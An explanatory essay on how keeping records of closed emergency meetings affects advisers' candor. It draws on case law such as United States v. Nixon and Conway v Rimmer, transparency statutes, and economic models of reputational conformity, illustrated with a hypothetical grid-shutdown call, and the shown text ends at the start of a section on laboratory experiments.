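# Frank advice and record-keeping in emergency decision bodies

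## Kinds of record and what candor means

Governments, regulators and companies give some urgent decisions to small groups that meet in private. A record of such a meeting lets other people check the decision, learn from it and work out who was responsible. It may also make the people in the room more guarded, because their words could later be quoted in a newspaper or a courtroom. The dispute over record-keeping in emergencies is about how much records discourage frankness, and whether some way of keeping them avoids this.

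Suppose an automated system that balances a region's electricity starts issuing switching orders that no operator gave. Eight people join a call. They have an hour to decide whether to shut the system down, which would black out two cities for most of a night. An engineer thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the alarm is false. A lawyer doubts that the group has the authority to order a shutdown. Before either has spoken, the secretary asks whether to record the call.

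These eight are an emergency body, a small group with authority to take urgent, high-stakes decisions outside normal procedure. Candor means saying in a meeting what one believes, including doubts, dissent and unpopular options. The engineer would show candor by saying "one in three", and the lawyer by voicing her doubt. A chilling effect occurs when a speaker holds back lawful, useful speech for fear of later disclosure. An example would be if the recorder were turned on and the engineer, thinking of the inquiry, said only that the readings need more checks.

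The definition does not cover everything people leave unsaid. If the engineer keeps quiet because her boss is chairing the meeting, switching off the recorder will not help. If the recorder only deters someone from an insult or a bluff, the group has lost nothing. Candor also does not guarantee accuracy, since a frank estimate of one in three may still be a bad one.

### Four kinds of record

The secretary can keep several kinds of record. The main ones differ in how much they capture and in whether they include attribution, which links each statement to the person who made it.

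| Kind of record | What it captures | What it costs in the meeting | What it can later prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log: time-stamped entries, written as events happen | What the group decided, who decided it and on what information | One person's attention throughout, and short pauses to settle the wording | The order of events and what the group knew at each point, but little of the argument |
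| Unattributed minutes: a written summary without names beside the views | Topics, options, reasons and objections | A note-taker; little exposure for any one speaker | That somebody raised an objection, but not who |
| Attributed minutes: the same summary with names | Who took which position | A note-taker who knows the speakers; some people will talk for the page | Who advised what, in the note-taker's paraphrase, which the speaker can dispute |
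| Verbatim record: an audio recording or word-for-word transcript | Every audible word, including jokes and half-formed ideas | Almost no labor, but the greatest exposure for each speaker | Exact words and their order, where a listener can tell the voices apart |

A group can combine these kinds of record, for example by naming members beside their votes but not in the discussion, or by keeping a log for its own use during the night and a recording for others to open later. None of the four captures what people thought but did not say, which makes it hard to measure a chilling effect from the records alone.

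### Creating, keeping and opening a record

The question of whether there should be a record covers three separate acts: creating the record, preserving it, and giving other people access to it. Different rules can govern each act, and a failure at one stage can make a good rule at the next ineffective.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) is a clear example. Henry Kissinger gave the Library of Congress notes of the telephone calls he made as Secretary of State. Journalists and scholars then requested them from the State Department under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets anyone request the records of federal agencies. The Court held that the department had not withheld the notes, because it no longer had them, even assuming Kissinger had removed them unlawfully. The requesters therefore got nothing. The majority wrote that FOIA does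 not oblige agencies "to create or retain documents", only to give access to those they have created and retained. Other statutes imposed duties to create and keep records, but private requesters could not sue under them. The Archivist of the United States had asked Kissinger for the notes, but he refused, and the government did not sue.

Rules can also require agencies to keep records without requiring them to create any. State and local agencies in Washington State usually have no duty to record a meeting, according to the Washington State Archives' *Electronic Records Management* (2021), but once an agency makes a recording, it must keep it for as long as the retention schedule requires. An official who worries about disclosure can therefore choose not to record. This is a form of record avoidance, which means moving discussion to places that leave no lasting record or never making a record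 at all. *Electronic Records Management* gives only logistical difficulty and financial cost as reasons against recording, and does not mention candor.

A recording can embarrass the engineer only if someone hears it, so her worry depends on whether she expects that to happen, who she thinks will hear it, and whether she will still have a career to damage when they do. The expected harm to her from speaking frankly is roughly *s* × *a* × *h*, where *s* is the chance that a record of her remark survives, *a* is the chance that, if it does, someone who could use it against her gets hold of it in time to hurt her, and *h* is the harm if that happens.

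A rule that requires recording pushes *s* close to 1 but does not determine *a*. If a call has no official record, with an even chance that somebody's private notes survive and an even chance that those notes reach a reporter, the expected harm to the engineer is 0.25*h*. If the call is fully recorded under a lock that she gives one chance in twenty of failing while the recording still matters, the expected harm is 0.05*h*. These numbers are invented, and *h* is probably larger for a recording, since she can dispute a colleague's notes but not her own voice. Still, the compulsory recording can be safer for her.

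A good reply is that *a* matters only if a record exists, and no promise of secrecy can then reduce it to zero, because courts issue subpoenas, insiders leak, and a later legislature can change the rules. The engineer also acts on her own estimate of *a*, made in seconds under stress, and she may not believe the promise. A rule on creating records therefore does not settle the candor question by itself, but it makes people's trust in the rule on access more important.

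### Who knows, and when the record was written

A record's value also depends on whether the participants know about it. People don't hold back because of a recorder they don't know about, which is a large part of why historians value the tapes that President Kennedy secretly made of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm) during the Cuban missile crisis. But secret taping is a poor basis for a standing rule, because once people learn that one chair did it, they have reason to suspect the next one.

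The other variable is whether somebody made the record at the time or reconstructed it afterwards. Suppose the shutdown goes ahead and the alarm turns out to be false. If the log has an entry at 14:10 reading "engineering estimate: one in three that alarm is false", an inquiry can see that the group knew the risk and accepted it. If the secretary writes the minutes two days later, knowing the outcome can affect what everyone remembers. The engineer may recall having been firmer than she was, and a colleague may not recall her speaking. An honest reconstruction is still useful for the sequence of events and the reasons people now give, but it is weak evidence of how sure anyone was at the time, which is often an inquiry's main question.

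### What a record is for

The first use of a record comes during the emergency. After ten hours a second team takes over, and it needs to know which orders are in force and why. A Senate committee made this use its main argument for the Federal Records Act of 1950. In a report that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in the Kissinger case, the committee wrote that records exist "first of all to serve the administrative and executive purposes of the organization" that creates them, ahead of the needs of archives and later generations. The group also needs records to correct errors. If someone finds at 15:00 that a sensor reading from 14:05 was wrong, the group has to trace which decisions relied on it. A decision log is better for both purposes than ten hours of audio, which no incoming team has time to play.

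Establishing legal responsibility requires a different kind of record, one that names who gave the order and who advised it and that can be read by someone outside the group, such as a court or an inspector general. People who want lessons for the next crisis need the reasons and the rejected options, and can usually do without the names. Historians want all of this information but can wait for it.

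The uses therefore differ in who must have access and how soon. Insiders need the record within minutes for handover and correction. For an inquiry, a few officials, who may be under a duty of confidence, need it within months. Hardly any of these uses requires a public transcript the next morning. But a voter who wants to judge the eight at the next election needs the record sooner than a historian does, and would be harmed by a long delay in its release.

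### Closed meetings that the law already records

American law has required some private deliberation to be recorded since 1976, when Congress passed the Government in the Sunshine Act. The Act applies to federal agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, that are headed by a group of members, most of whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. There are about 50 such agencies, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure. Their meetings are open by default, but members can close one on any of ten grounds by a majority vote of the whole membership.

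*Text of the Government in the Sunshine Act*, a copy of the statute from the Washington privacy group EPIC, shows that an agency must keep a complete transcript or electronic recording of every closed meeting (subsection (f)). The agency may keep minutes instead only if the meeting was closed because it concerned bank examination reports, information that could set off financial speculation or endanger a financial institution, or litigation or formal adjudication. Those minutes must still give the reasons for any action, "a description of each of the views expressed on any item", and each member's vote in any roll call. The agency must keep the record for at least two years, or until one year after the related proceeding ends, whichever is later.

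Members normally announce a meeting a week ahead. If a majority votes that business cannot wait, they may meet sooner and announce the meeting as early as practicable. The recording duty in subsection (f) has no similar exception for urgent meetings.

Access to the record is decided separately, item by item. The agency must promptly release whatever does not fall under one of the ten grounds, and a judge may inspect the rest in private. About a week after the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was holding closed meetings on the accident, with a transcript. On April 17 its general counsel, Bickwit (1979), recommended in *TMI-2 Transcripts* releasing two days of transcripts in full and cutting from a third day only the passages about candidates to lead an investigation. He thought there was an arguable case for withholding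 all discussion of how to set up that investigation, but called it relatively weak.

The pages attached to his memo show what a verbatim record picks up. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, asks those present to hold in "absolute confidence" a plan to put a working reactor in South Carolina into a state close to Three Mile Island's, to gather data on cooling it without pumps. Another commissioner jokes about how that would sound if somebody put it carelessly. Later the members edit a text to read that their staff is now "reasonably confident" about the main factors, and one of them points out that they are committing the staff to this in its absence. Minutes would probably have reduced that exchange to "the wording was agreed". The transcript also has gaps where people spoke at once and the typist could only note that they had. It shows that officials in a crisis will say awkward things on a record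 that the law obliges them to keep, though it cannot show what they left out.

In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was far less forthcoming than it had been in 1979, although its duty to create the record, under the same statute, had not changed. When asked for its records of closed meetings on restarting the plant's other reactor, it found eleven transcripts and three sets of minutes, and released portions of two transcripts. On an appeal over an earlier set of records, from 1981 to 1983, it released only parts of one more transcript.

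Minnesota applies a similar rule to its public bodies, including local governments. Under section 13D.05, in Minnesota Statutes' *Meetings Having Data Classified as Not Public* (2025), a public body must electronically record every closed meeting, except one closed under attorney-client privilege, and keep the recording for at least three years. It must keep recordings of closed discussions of security and emergency response procedures for at least four years, and make any related financial decisions in an open meeting. The security provision probably applies to planning more often than to a crisis in progress, but the general rule has no exception for urgency. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Recording Closed Meetings* (2026) reminded local officials of the rule on July 17, 2026.

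In Minnesota, some recordings also become public after a particular event. A recording about buying or selling property opens once the deal is completed or abandoned, and one about labor negotiations opens once the body has signed its labor contracts for the budget year, according to *Tape recording requirements*, a state-by-state guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Nevada also requires tapes of closed meetings, but New Jersey does not. Arizona requires minutes or a recording of every closed session and keeps them confidential, with limited exceptions, according to the committee's *Closed meetings or executive sessions*. Sealing an archive for a fixed number of years is another way to separate keeping a record from releasing it.

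These laws have a large gap in emergencies. The Sunshine Act uses FOIA's definition of an agency, which, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1980, excludes the President's immediate staff and any unit whose sole function is to advise and assist the President. A group of crisis advisers like ExComm falls outside that definition, and the Presidential Records Act (PRA) of 1978 governs its papers instead.

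Members of agencies covered by the Sunshine Act have complained about its effect on candor since its early years. In a 1984 recommendation, ACUS found that the open-meeting requirement had made members reluctant to discuss certain important matters and had weakened collective decision-making. Because that finding concerns meetings held in front of an audience, it provides little evidence about how recording affects candor in closed meetings. Members also could not close a meeting just to speak freely. ACUS explains that the Sunshine Act, unlike FOIA, has no exemption for internal deliberation, and in 1989 a federal court ruled that an advisory commission could not justify closing a meeting by arguing that privacy would make discussion more candid.

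Members could also avoid a transcript by notation voting, in which they circulate papers and vote without meeting. An appeals court had held in 1978 that they may settle matters this way. By 2014 ACUS was recommending that agencies publish summaries of the business they settled by notation voting.

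## The argument that records silence frank advice

The claim that records make advisers guarded is usually supported by citing the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). A special prosecutor wanted tapes of President Nixon's conversations with his aides for a criminal trial arising from the Watergate scandal, and Nixon claimed an absolute privilege to withhold them. The Court ruled against him but accepted his argument that advisers need confidentiality to speak frankly. It wrote that people who expect their remarks to become public might "temper candor with a concern for appearances" and look after themselves, which would make decisions worse. The Court cited "human experience" as its evidence and called the importance of confidentiality too plain to require further discussion.

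It does require further discussion, because that one sentence runs together several claims that could be true or false separately. Applied to the record of a private meeting, the argument has five premises:

1. Advisers foresee that outsiders may learn what they said.
2. Because they foresee this, they say something different.
3. The change makes their advice worse.
4. Worse advice leads to worse decisions.
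5. The harm from those decisions is greater than the value of the record.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and the effect shrinks at every step. As an invented example, suppose a hundred groups like the eight people who must decide whether to black out two cities all record their calls. In sixty groups, somebody thinks about a later inquiry before speaking, and in twenty of those, that person drops or softens a remark. In ten of the twenty, the remark was sound and nobody else made it, and in two of those ten, it would have changed the decision for the better. Recording has then made a speaker nervous in most of the groups but led to a worse decision in only two. The last premise holds only if the hundred records are worth less than avoiding those two worse decisions.

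### How likely disclosure has to be

In the Nixon case, the Court could not conclude that advisers would hold back because of the "infrequent occasions of disclosure" in criminal prosecutions. A judge would also review the tapes in private first, and Nixon had not claimed that they contained military or diplomatic secrets. In the rough formula for expected harm, *s* × *a* × *h*, the tapes had certainly survived, but an aide speaking in the Oval Office would have put *a* close to zero. The Court confined this reasoning to criminal trials, and a footnote left open how to treat civil suits, state secrets and demands from Congress.

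The Justice Department used that opening in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), an April 1 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers advise the executive branch. The opinion concludes that the Act is unconstitutional, mainly because it exceeds the powers of Congress, but a few pages concern candor. In a footnote, the office repeats its earlier advice that congressional requests for internal discussions are "anything but infrequent". These requests also range more widely than a criminal case, are not restrained by rules of evidence, and often come from committees that oppose the administration. An adviser therefore has more reason to fear that somebody will quote a frank remark out of context.

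The office then explains why advisers might worry even though the PRA lets Presidents claim executive privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications. An adviser can't know whether anyone will later claim privilege for what she says. Claiming it hurts a President politically. If a former President claims it, the incumbent may refuse to uphold the claim, and the former President must go to court, where he may lose. After he dies, only the incumbent can claim it, and the incumbent may not want to. Records can also be disclosed by mistake, because White House staff must keep and review an enormous volume of material, and anything nobody has identified as needing protection becomes public under the PRA.

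Its remaining complaint is the burden on staff. The White House has few people, and sorting records takes time they could spend advising the President. The office adds that accidental disclosure is more likely when staff skimp on the sorting. But the burden would be just as heavy if every adviser spoke completely frankly, so it is a general drawback of keeping records and provides little evidence about their effect on candor.

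The part about uncertainty is more persuasive, because it accurately describes how little an adviser can know about what will happen to her words. But it supports only the first premise. The office says that the Act "may chill" advisers but names no adviser who held back. It takes much of the reasoning from its own earlier opinions on aides who testify before congressional committees, and concedes that the analogy is imperfect. A witness can blurt something out under hostile questioning, but a reviewer can take time to go through a file carefully.

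In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia answered the office on May 20, holding that the Act was likely constitutional. It wrote that merely invoking a chilling effect was not enough. The President alone controls access to the records while he is in office. Afterwards they generally stay closed for five years, and he can close some categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve. By then, the court reasoned, the issue will be less contentious, and a former President can still ask a judge to protect a particular document. Given these protections, the court found it "difficult to imagine" that advisers would withhold honest opinions from the President. As for the burden, the government had offered no evidence of the resources it spent, and every President had complied with the Act for almost fifty years.

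This is a good answer about newspapers and historians but a weaker one about Congress, the subject of the footnote. As the court recounts, the Archivist may release restricted records to a congressional committee or in response to a subpoena, so a twelve-year closure gives limited comfort to an adviser who fears a hearing two years after the administration ends. A privilege claim might still protect her, but it is again uncertain who will make one. The fifty years of compliance are also weaker evidence than they look, because a President who never learns what his aides decided not to tell him has no reason to complain.

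The day after the opinion, however, the White House Counsel told staff to keep preserving material related to their work. If preserving records were enough to silence people, that instruction would have the same effect, so the disagreement about candor is over who gets access to the records and when.

In 1975 a British court considered how long Cabinet discussions should stay confidential. Richard Crossman, a minister in Harold Wilson's government from 1964 to 1970, had been open about keeping a diary, according to the University of London's *A Classic Case in Public Law* (2014). His colleagues therefore had warning that their words might be published. When the *Sunday Times* published extracts, the Attorney-General sought an injunction. In *Attorney-General v Jonathan Cape Ltd* the court accepted that "premature disclosure" of individual ministers' views could damage free discussion. It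 tied this harm to collective responsibility, the convention that ministers publicly support Cabinet decisions or resign. But it refused the injunction. The events were about ten years old, and King's College London's *Case Comment* explains that publication would no longer affect the convention, so the discussions had stopped being confidential. Lord Widgery, who gave the judgment, thought a fixed period such as 30 years would be "excessively restrictive".

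The case gives some support for a ten-year seal and is often cited for that purpose. Lord Widgery considered how publication in 1975 would affect the ministers of that year. He did not have to decide whether ministers in 1965 had been careful because a diarist was present, which anyone designing a system of records needs to consider.

The Spectator's *A judgement for more open government*, published that October, went further and doubted that immediate disclosure would do much harm either. The magazine pointed out that any citizen in Sweden could read the Prime Minister's official correspondence, and that even current Cabinet discussions there were free of the restraints the Attorney-General wanted. Sweden is good evidence that government can function without secrecy, but weak evidence against the milder claim that people become more guarded, because a government can still function when its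 ministers put less in their letters.

### Why people might hold back

The Supreme Court gave one historical example for the claim that expected disclosure changes speech. The delegates who drafted the American Constitution in 1787 met in complete privacy, and most of them acknowledged that they could not have written that kind of document otherwise. The Convention did keep records, which stayed sealed for more than 30 years, according to the same footnote. The example therefore supports meeting in private and releasing records after a long delay, but not writing nothing down.

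Records might discourage frank advice by making officials afraid of looking inconsistent. *Opening Doors*, a 2004 conference paper on freedom-of-information laws, sets out the case for secrecy before arguing that such laws can coexist with cabinet government. Part of that case is that good decisions depend on officials changing their positions as they listen to each other, and a reader who sees the change later may take it for hypocrisy. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a false alarm at one in three, then lowers it to one in ten half an hour later, after new readings. The group needs her to revise her estimate like this, but a headline could say "engineer changed her story".

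British governments argued for decades that officials' need for candor justified withholding whole classes of documents from the courts, whatever each one contained. Hansard (1956), the official report of debates in Parliament, includes a statement to the House of Lords that the law allowed this because the public service needed "freedom and candour of communication". The statement also acknowledged criticism of the practice, especially where the government was in much the same position as any other party to a lawsuit.

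The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reconsidered the practice in 1968. According to ICLR's *Conway v Rimmer (Note)*, the disputed papers were reports relevant to a claim for malicious prosecution, and a minister had objected to releasing any document of that class. The judges decided that courts could inspect such papers and overrule the minister. In *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), Lord Reid agreed with what he took to be the almost universal view that Cabinet minutes should stay closed until they are only of historical interest. But he did not think many people would give a loss of candor as the reason.

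Lord Reid's own reason was that early disclosure would "create or fan ill-informed or captious public or political criticism". This harm differs from a chilling effect, which happens in the meeting, before anyone publishes anything. It comes after publication, when ministers are trying to carry out a policy and people who don't know the background seize on stray remarks from the discussion. It would arise even if every minister had been perfectly frank, and a franker discussion would give fault-finders more to use. Someone can therefore reject the claim that records change what advisers say and still want Cabinet minutes closed.

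One objection to Lord Reid's reason is that officials are badly placed to judge which criticism of them is ill-informed, and some of what they would call captious is the scrutiny that records exist to allow. His reason also weakens as the policy passes into history. It is a reason to delay access to minutes, but it does not excuse a group for failing to create them.

### Officials who stop writing and officials who stop speaking

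When officials say that disclosure will have a chilling effect, they may mean that people will write less down, or that people will say less to each other. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decides complaints about refused freedom-of-information requests. Its internal guidance for case officers, *Record keeping arguments*, gives little or no weight to the claim that disclosure will stop officials making full records. Under the guidance, the claim that disclosure will inhibit the discussion itself may be convincing if the public authority can justify it for the particular information at stake.

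A tribunal that heard the first kind of claim regarded it "with considerable scepticism", partly because a responsible public body has a duty to keep suitable minutes whether or not the public may see them. In another case, the tribunal heard that officials preferred to advise ministers orally for fear of disclosure, and witnesses acknowledged that this was bad practice that managers could correct. If officials respond to a disclosure law by neglecting their minutes, granting them secrecy would reward the neglect. Managers cannot correct silence in the same way, because nobody can order a colleague to mention a doubt she has kept to herself.

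The ICO places a third claim between these two, that thin records harm later discussions. The London borough of Merton wanted to withhold draft notes of a budget-style "Star Chamber" meeting. It argued that disclosure would lead staff to stop taking such notes, and that people who had missed the meeting would then struggle to refine its proposals. The ICO thought this opinion reasonable but gave it little weight because effective management could solve the problem, and it found in favor of disclosure.

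When a discussion takes place by email, the messages are both the conversation and the record of it. The ICO says that if officials avoid putting unpopular views in an exchange of emails, the thinner record is evidence that the discussion has suffered. It has reached different conclusions about two documents from the same department. It did not accept, for one, that possible disclosure would stop officials doing their duty to advise and record, but it accepted, for the other, that people might express such views less candidly if they expected the public to see them.

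The way an emergency group chooses to talk therefore affects how much of its discussion must be preserved. If the eight people discuss the shutdown on a voice call while a secretary keeps a decision log, a duty to preserve records covers the log but not most of what they say. If they use a group chat instead, the same duty covers every half-formed suggestion.

The ICO's approach has a weakness as a guide to designing such a group, because much of the tribunals' scepticism is about what officials ought to do. One tribunal moved from "should" to "would" when it said that civil servants would not undermine a law passed by Parliament. The ICO does say that the evidence for thinner records is largely anecdotal and that some research points the other way. But a rule for emergencies has to allow for the possibility that record avoidance is common even though it is improper.

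### Whether exposure makes advice worse

American agencies have a deliberative privilege, a legal right to withhold advice and discussion that preceded a government decision. Weaver and Jones's *The Deliberative Process Privilege* describes it as a branch of executive privilege that mainly affects the everyday work of the federal government. In a Forest Service case published by FindLaw, an appeals court gave its purpose as preventing "injury to the quality of agency decisions" by protecting frank written discussion, the kind the ICO is often least willing to protect. The privilege rests on the assumption that officials give better advice when they write only for colleagues.

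Gerald Wetlaufer, a law professor at the University of Iowa, disputed this at length in *Justifying Secrecy* (1990). He objected to a *general* deliberative privilege, which protects a memo because it contains advice, whether or not releasing it would do any harm. One point against such a privilege is that exposure may improve advice. Someone who expects a critical reader has a reason to check her figures, give her sources and leave out what she can't defend. If that effect is large enough, the third premise has the direction of the effect wrong.

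Three other lawyers, Eric Lane, Frederick Schwarz and Emily Berman, made a similar case in more detail in a 2010 article that the Federation of American Scientists summarized. They called the Nixon Court's premise "a highly contestable view of human nature" and argued that secrecy can itself suppress dissent, because a majority that expects no outside scrutiny feels freer to silence people who disagree. They cited accounts of the George W. Bush administration in which advisers did not challenge policies even though the discussions were confidential. They also noted that the Constitution lets Congress deliberate in secret, but Congress rarely does.

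A record protects some speakers. If the lawyer on the shutdown call thinks the group lacks authority, minutes showing that she said so are her best defense at an inquiry. Without them, colleagues can later claim nobody raised the point. A chair who knows the minutes will show the lawyer's objection also has to give some answer to it.

Wisconsin Watch (2016) describes the philosophy behind Wisconsin's public records law as "outside scrutiny improves the process". It reports that the law's drafters considered and rejected provisions like the federal exemption for deliberative documents. Memos to file, letters between agencies and consultants' reports are routinely available in Wisconsin, though federal agencies can withhold them. Wisconsin shows that a government can operate under such a rule, but the rule alone doesn't show whether the state's memos are better than federal ones.

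Defenders of the privilege can fairly reply that "advice" covers several kinds of speech. Exposure probably improves what someone can prepare, such as figures and legal citations. But it may discourage guesses, admissions of ignorance and options that the speaker only half believes in, which are often most useful early in a discussion. Even the summary of the 2010 article includes the concession that people might be readier in private to reveal uncertainty and to consider risky or improbable alternatives. American judges have often made this point by saying that officials should not have to work in a fishbowl.

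Objections made for the record can also be bad advice. A lawyer who mainly wants to protect herself can object to everything without being candid, and her colleagues then can't tell which objections she means.

Exposure can therefore improve or worsen advice, depending on the kind of remark and what the speaker fears. This makes a blanket privilege hard to justify, and Wetlaufer has the stronger argument on that point. But the mixed effect of exposure is a much weaker objection to protecting one kind of conversation for a limited time, as Lane, Schwarz and Berman accept. They wanted a presumption of openness, with secrecy available where disclosure risked significant harm to the nation rather than to officials' political prospects.

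### From worse advice to a worse decision

A group can receive worse advice and still decide well. Another member may make the missing point, the chair may already know it, or the decision may not depend on it. The premise that worse advice means worse decisions is most plausible when only one person has the relevant knowledge. If the engineer says "the readings need more checks" instead of "one in three", for example, nobody else on the call can supply the number.

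Frankness can also serve a bad purpose. The 2010 article uses an example from the Nixon tapes, in which the President could explore having the CIA interfere with an FBI investigation. Deterring that conversation would have been a gain. Defining a chilling effect as the loss of *lawful, useful* speech excludes such cases from the argument, but in practice a recording rule deters both improper suggestions and awkward but valuable ones. Judging the rule therefore requires an estimate of how common each is.

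The remaining question is how the chilling effect compares with the value of the record. In United States v. Nixon, the case people cite for the chilling effect, the Supreme Court weighed the two for a criminal trial and ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes. It called the interest in confidentiality "weighty indeed", but Nixon had stated that interest only in general terms, while the prosecutor needed specific evidence for a particular trial.

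To justify keeping no record, a group has to show that even records less exposed than a transcript in next week's newspaper would each do more harm to candor than they are worth. These include unattributed minutes, a bare decision log and a transcript sealed for ten years. This is much harder than showing that the newspaper transcript would do more harm than good, and the arguments of 1974, 1975 and 2026 all concern when someone should get access to an existing record.

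### The argument in an emergency

The courts were mostly thinking about ordinary government, and several of the argument's premises change in strength in an emergency. Disclosure is easier to foresee: the Nixon Court could reassure advisers that a criminal court would rarely want their conversations, but people who cut power to two cities can expect an inquiry. The blame is also heavier, since members of the public may have died, and it can fall on a few identifiable people.

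Half-formed options also matter more in an emergency. In normal policy work, someone who doesn't want to think aloud can write a careful memo instead, and the group loses only a few days. When the group has an hour to decide, an option that nobody dares to mention half-formed may never come up. Mistakes are also harder to undo, so bad advice is more likely to cause serious harm.

The premise that people adjust their words to protect their reputations may be weaker in an emergency. Working out how a sentence will sound at an inquiry takes attention, which an engineer facing a blackout needs for the readings. Her fear of the blackout may also crowd out the fear of a later headline. But caution about being quoted can also be a habit, and officials who have spent years under oversight may use guarded phrases without thinking. They can also protect themselves by saying nothing, which takes no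 time. How these effects balance is an empirical question that legal argument can't settle.

Higher stakes also make the record more valuable, because the handover to a second team and the later inquiry both matter more, so higher stakes alone are not a reason to keep fewer records.

An emergency also makes silence risky for the adviser. If the engineer voices her doubt about the alarm and the alarm is real, an inquiry may blame her for any delay, by an amount *b*. If she says nothing and the alarm is false, the inquiry may blame her for a needless blackout, by an amount *c*. With a one-in-three chance of a false alarm, her expected blame is (2/3)*b* for speaking and (1/3)*c* for silence. If a record makes both kinds of blame more likely in the same proportion, it pushes her toward speaking only when *c* is more than twice *b*. If she puts the chance of a false alarm at one in twenty, *c*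 would have to be more than nineteen times *b*.

On this simple model, recording most discourages warnings that are unlikely to be right but would matter enormously if they were. The size of the effect depends on the wording of the entry and on how inquiries treat people who raised a reasonable doubt and turned out to be wrong. The engineer will look incompetent if the log records that she called the alarm false and it turns out to be real. Recording that she put the chance of a false alarm at one in three avoids this, because neither outcome would prove her wrong.

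## Experiments and studies of recorded committees

Economists have studied how exposure changes advice by using models, laboratory games and a natural experiment at the U.S. Federal Reserve. Psychologists have run experiments on people who must justify their judgments, and political scientists have asked officials directly. The economists mostly assume that advisers want to look competent, a narrower motive than fear of a lawsuit but one that nearly all professional advisers share.

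### Why a good adviser may say what people expect

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that an expert who cares about her reputation may discard useful information when others can see her recommendations. His example uses abstract states and signals, but it fits the engineer on the shutdown call. Suppose the alarm is equally likely to be real or false. The engineer studies the instruments, forms a private judgment and makes a recommendation, which the group follows. She is equally likely to be able or ordinary, and nobody, including her, knows which. An able engineer always recognizes a real alarm but can only guess about a false one. An ordinary engineer guesses in both cases.

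That gives eight equally likely cases:

| | Alarm is real | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Able engineer | Judges "real" in both cases | Judges "real" in one case, "false" in the other |
| Ordinary engineer | Judges "real" in one case, "false" in the other | Judges "real" in one case, "false" in the other |

Her private judgment is right in five of the eight cases. When she judges "false", she is right two times out of three, so the group should want to hear her judgment.

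Unfortunately for her, ordinary engineers judge alarms false more often than able ones do. Suppose a record will show both what she recommended and whether the alarm was real, and its readers assume she was honest. They will then put the chance that she is able at:

- 2/3 if she said "real" and the alarm was real;
- 1/2 if she said "real" and it was false;
- 1/2 if she said "false" and it was false;
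- 0 if she said "false" and it was real, because an able engineer never misses a real alarm.

Saying "real" never makes her look worse than saying "false", and it can make her look much better. If she privately judges the alarm false, readers will on average put the chance that she is able at 5/9 if she says "real" and at 1/3 if she says "false". So she says "real" whatever she thinks. Readers who understand this learn nothing from her advice, and the group is right only half the time.

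Now suppose outsiders learn only whether the group's decision was right. They rate her at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat gives 2/5 for a failure, but the eight cases give 1/3, and the argument holds with either figure.) She can improve her reputation only by being right, so she follows her own judgment, and the group is right five times in eight.

The conformity effect occurs when advisers whose words others can see say what people expect an able adviser to say, and withhold information that suggests otherwise. An adviser could conform without agreeing with the chair or the majority, for example by warning of danger in a profession that admires people who spot it early.

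Even in the model, recording advice does not always lead to conformity. If an able engineer could also recognize at least three-quarters of false alarms, engineers would still give honest advice on the record, and the record would be purely beneficial because it would help readers learn who is good at the job. Engineers conform when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other.

Prat's expert also doesn't care whether two cities lose power, but the example can be extended to an engineer who does. Let *w* be the value she puts on a correct decision, as a multiple of the value she puts on moving from "certainly ordinary" to "certainly able" in readers' eyes. Reporting her judgment of "false" raises the chance of a correct decision from 1/3 to 2/3 and lowers her expected reputation by 2/9. She tells the truth if *w*/3 exceeds 2/9, so *w* must exceed 2/3. If there is only a one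 in four chance that her report will settle the decision, *w* must exceed 8/3. A member is therefore most tempted to conform when she thinks the others will decide without her.

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, found that secret voting could lead members to go along with the bias of the voting procedure, because outsiders who see only the committee's decision judge each member by it. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would. Committees with visible votes are more likely to accept reforms.

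The two results differ partly because of what the experts know about themselves. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) reviewed this literature in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a study of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Experts who are unsure of their ability tend to conform, while those who know how good their judgment is have a reason to stand out. Even an expert who knows that his information is poor may take an unexpected position to look clever. Being recorded could therefore lead a junior analyst to repeat the consensus and a famous specialist to take a bold position to impress later readers.

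Prat's example leaves out preparation, because his expert gets her private judgment without effort. Real advisers have to prepare, and they prepare better when outsiders can judge the result more accurately, which is called the discipline effect. *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012) models members who must make an effort to inform themselves. They make more effort under transparency, which makes correct decisions more likely. Both effects should be larger for newcomers, because outsiders have not yet made up their minds about them.

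### Showing the advice and showing the result

Prat distinguished between letting people see an expert's action and letting them see its consequences. In his model, showing consequences helps, because only the fear of visible failure keeps an expert from conforming. Showing the action can do harm, especially before its consequences are known. His example is a health care reform, whose provisions the public can read at once but whose effects take years to appear.

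The practical advice is therefore to keep recommendations closed until people can judge their results. Prat pointed out that even Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out. This qualifies The Spectator's description of a government that works in full view.

His model also shows why promises of secrecy are hard to trust. Once the expert has given her advice, her audience always gains from seeing it, and gains most when a promise not to look was needed to keep her honest. A sensible adviser therefore knows that anyone who promises to keep advice closed will later be tempted to open it.

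*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that the case for making the consequences of decisions visible depends on different mistakes being roughly equal in harm. In an emergency they rarely are. Suppose a group must decide whether to shut down the power after an alarm that has a one in ten chance of being real. A needless blackout does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a real fault does 20. The expected harm is 0.9 from shutting down and 2 from staying on, so the group should shut down even though the alarm is probably false. But an adviser who knows that an inquiry will compare her verdict with the outcome can call the alarm false and be right nine times out of ten. This encourages her to back the likelier possibility, when the group needs her to weigh how bad each mistake would be.

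### What people do in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers give each participant private information, so they know exactly what each one withheld, which no archive can show as precisely.

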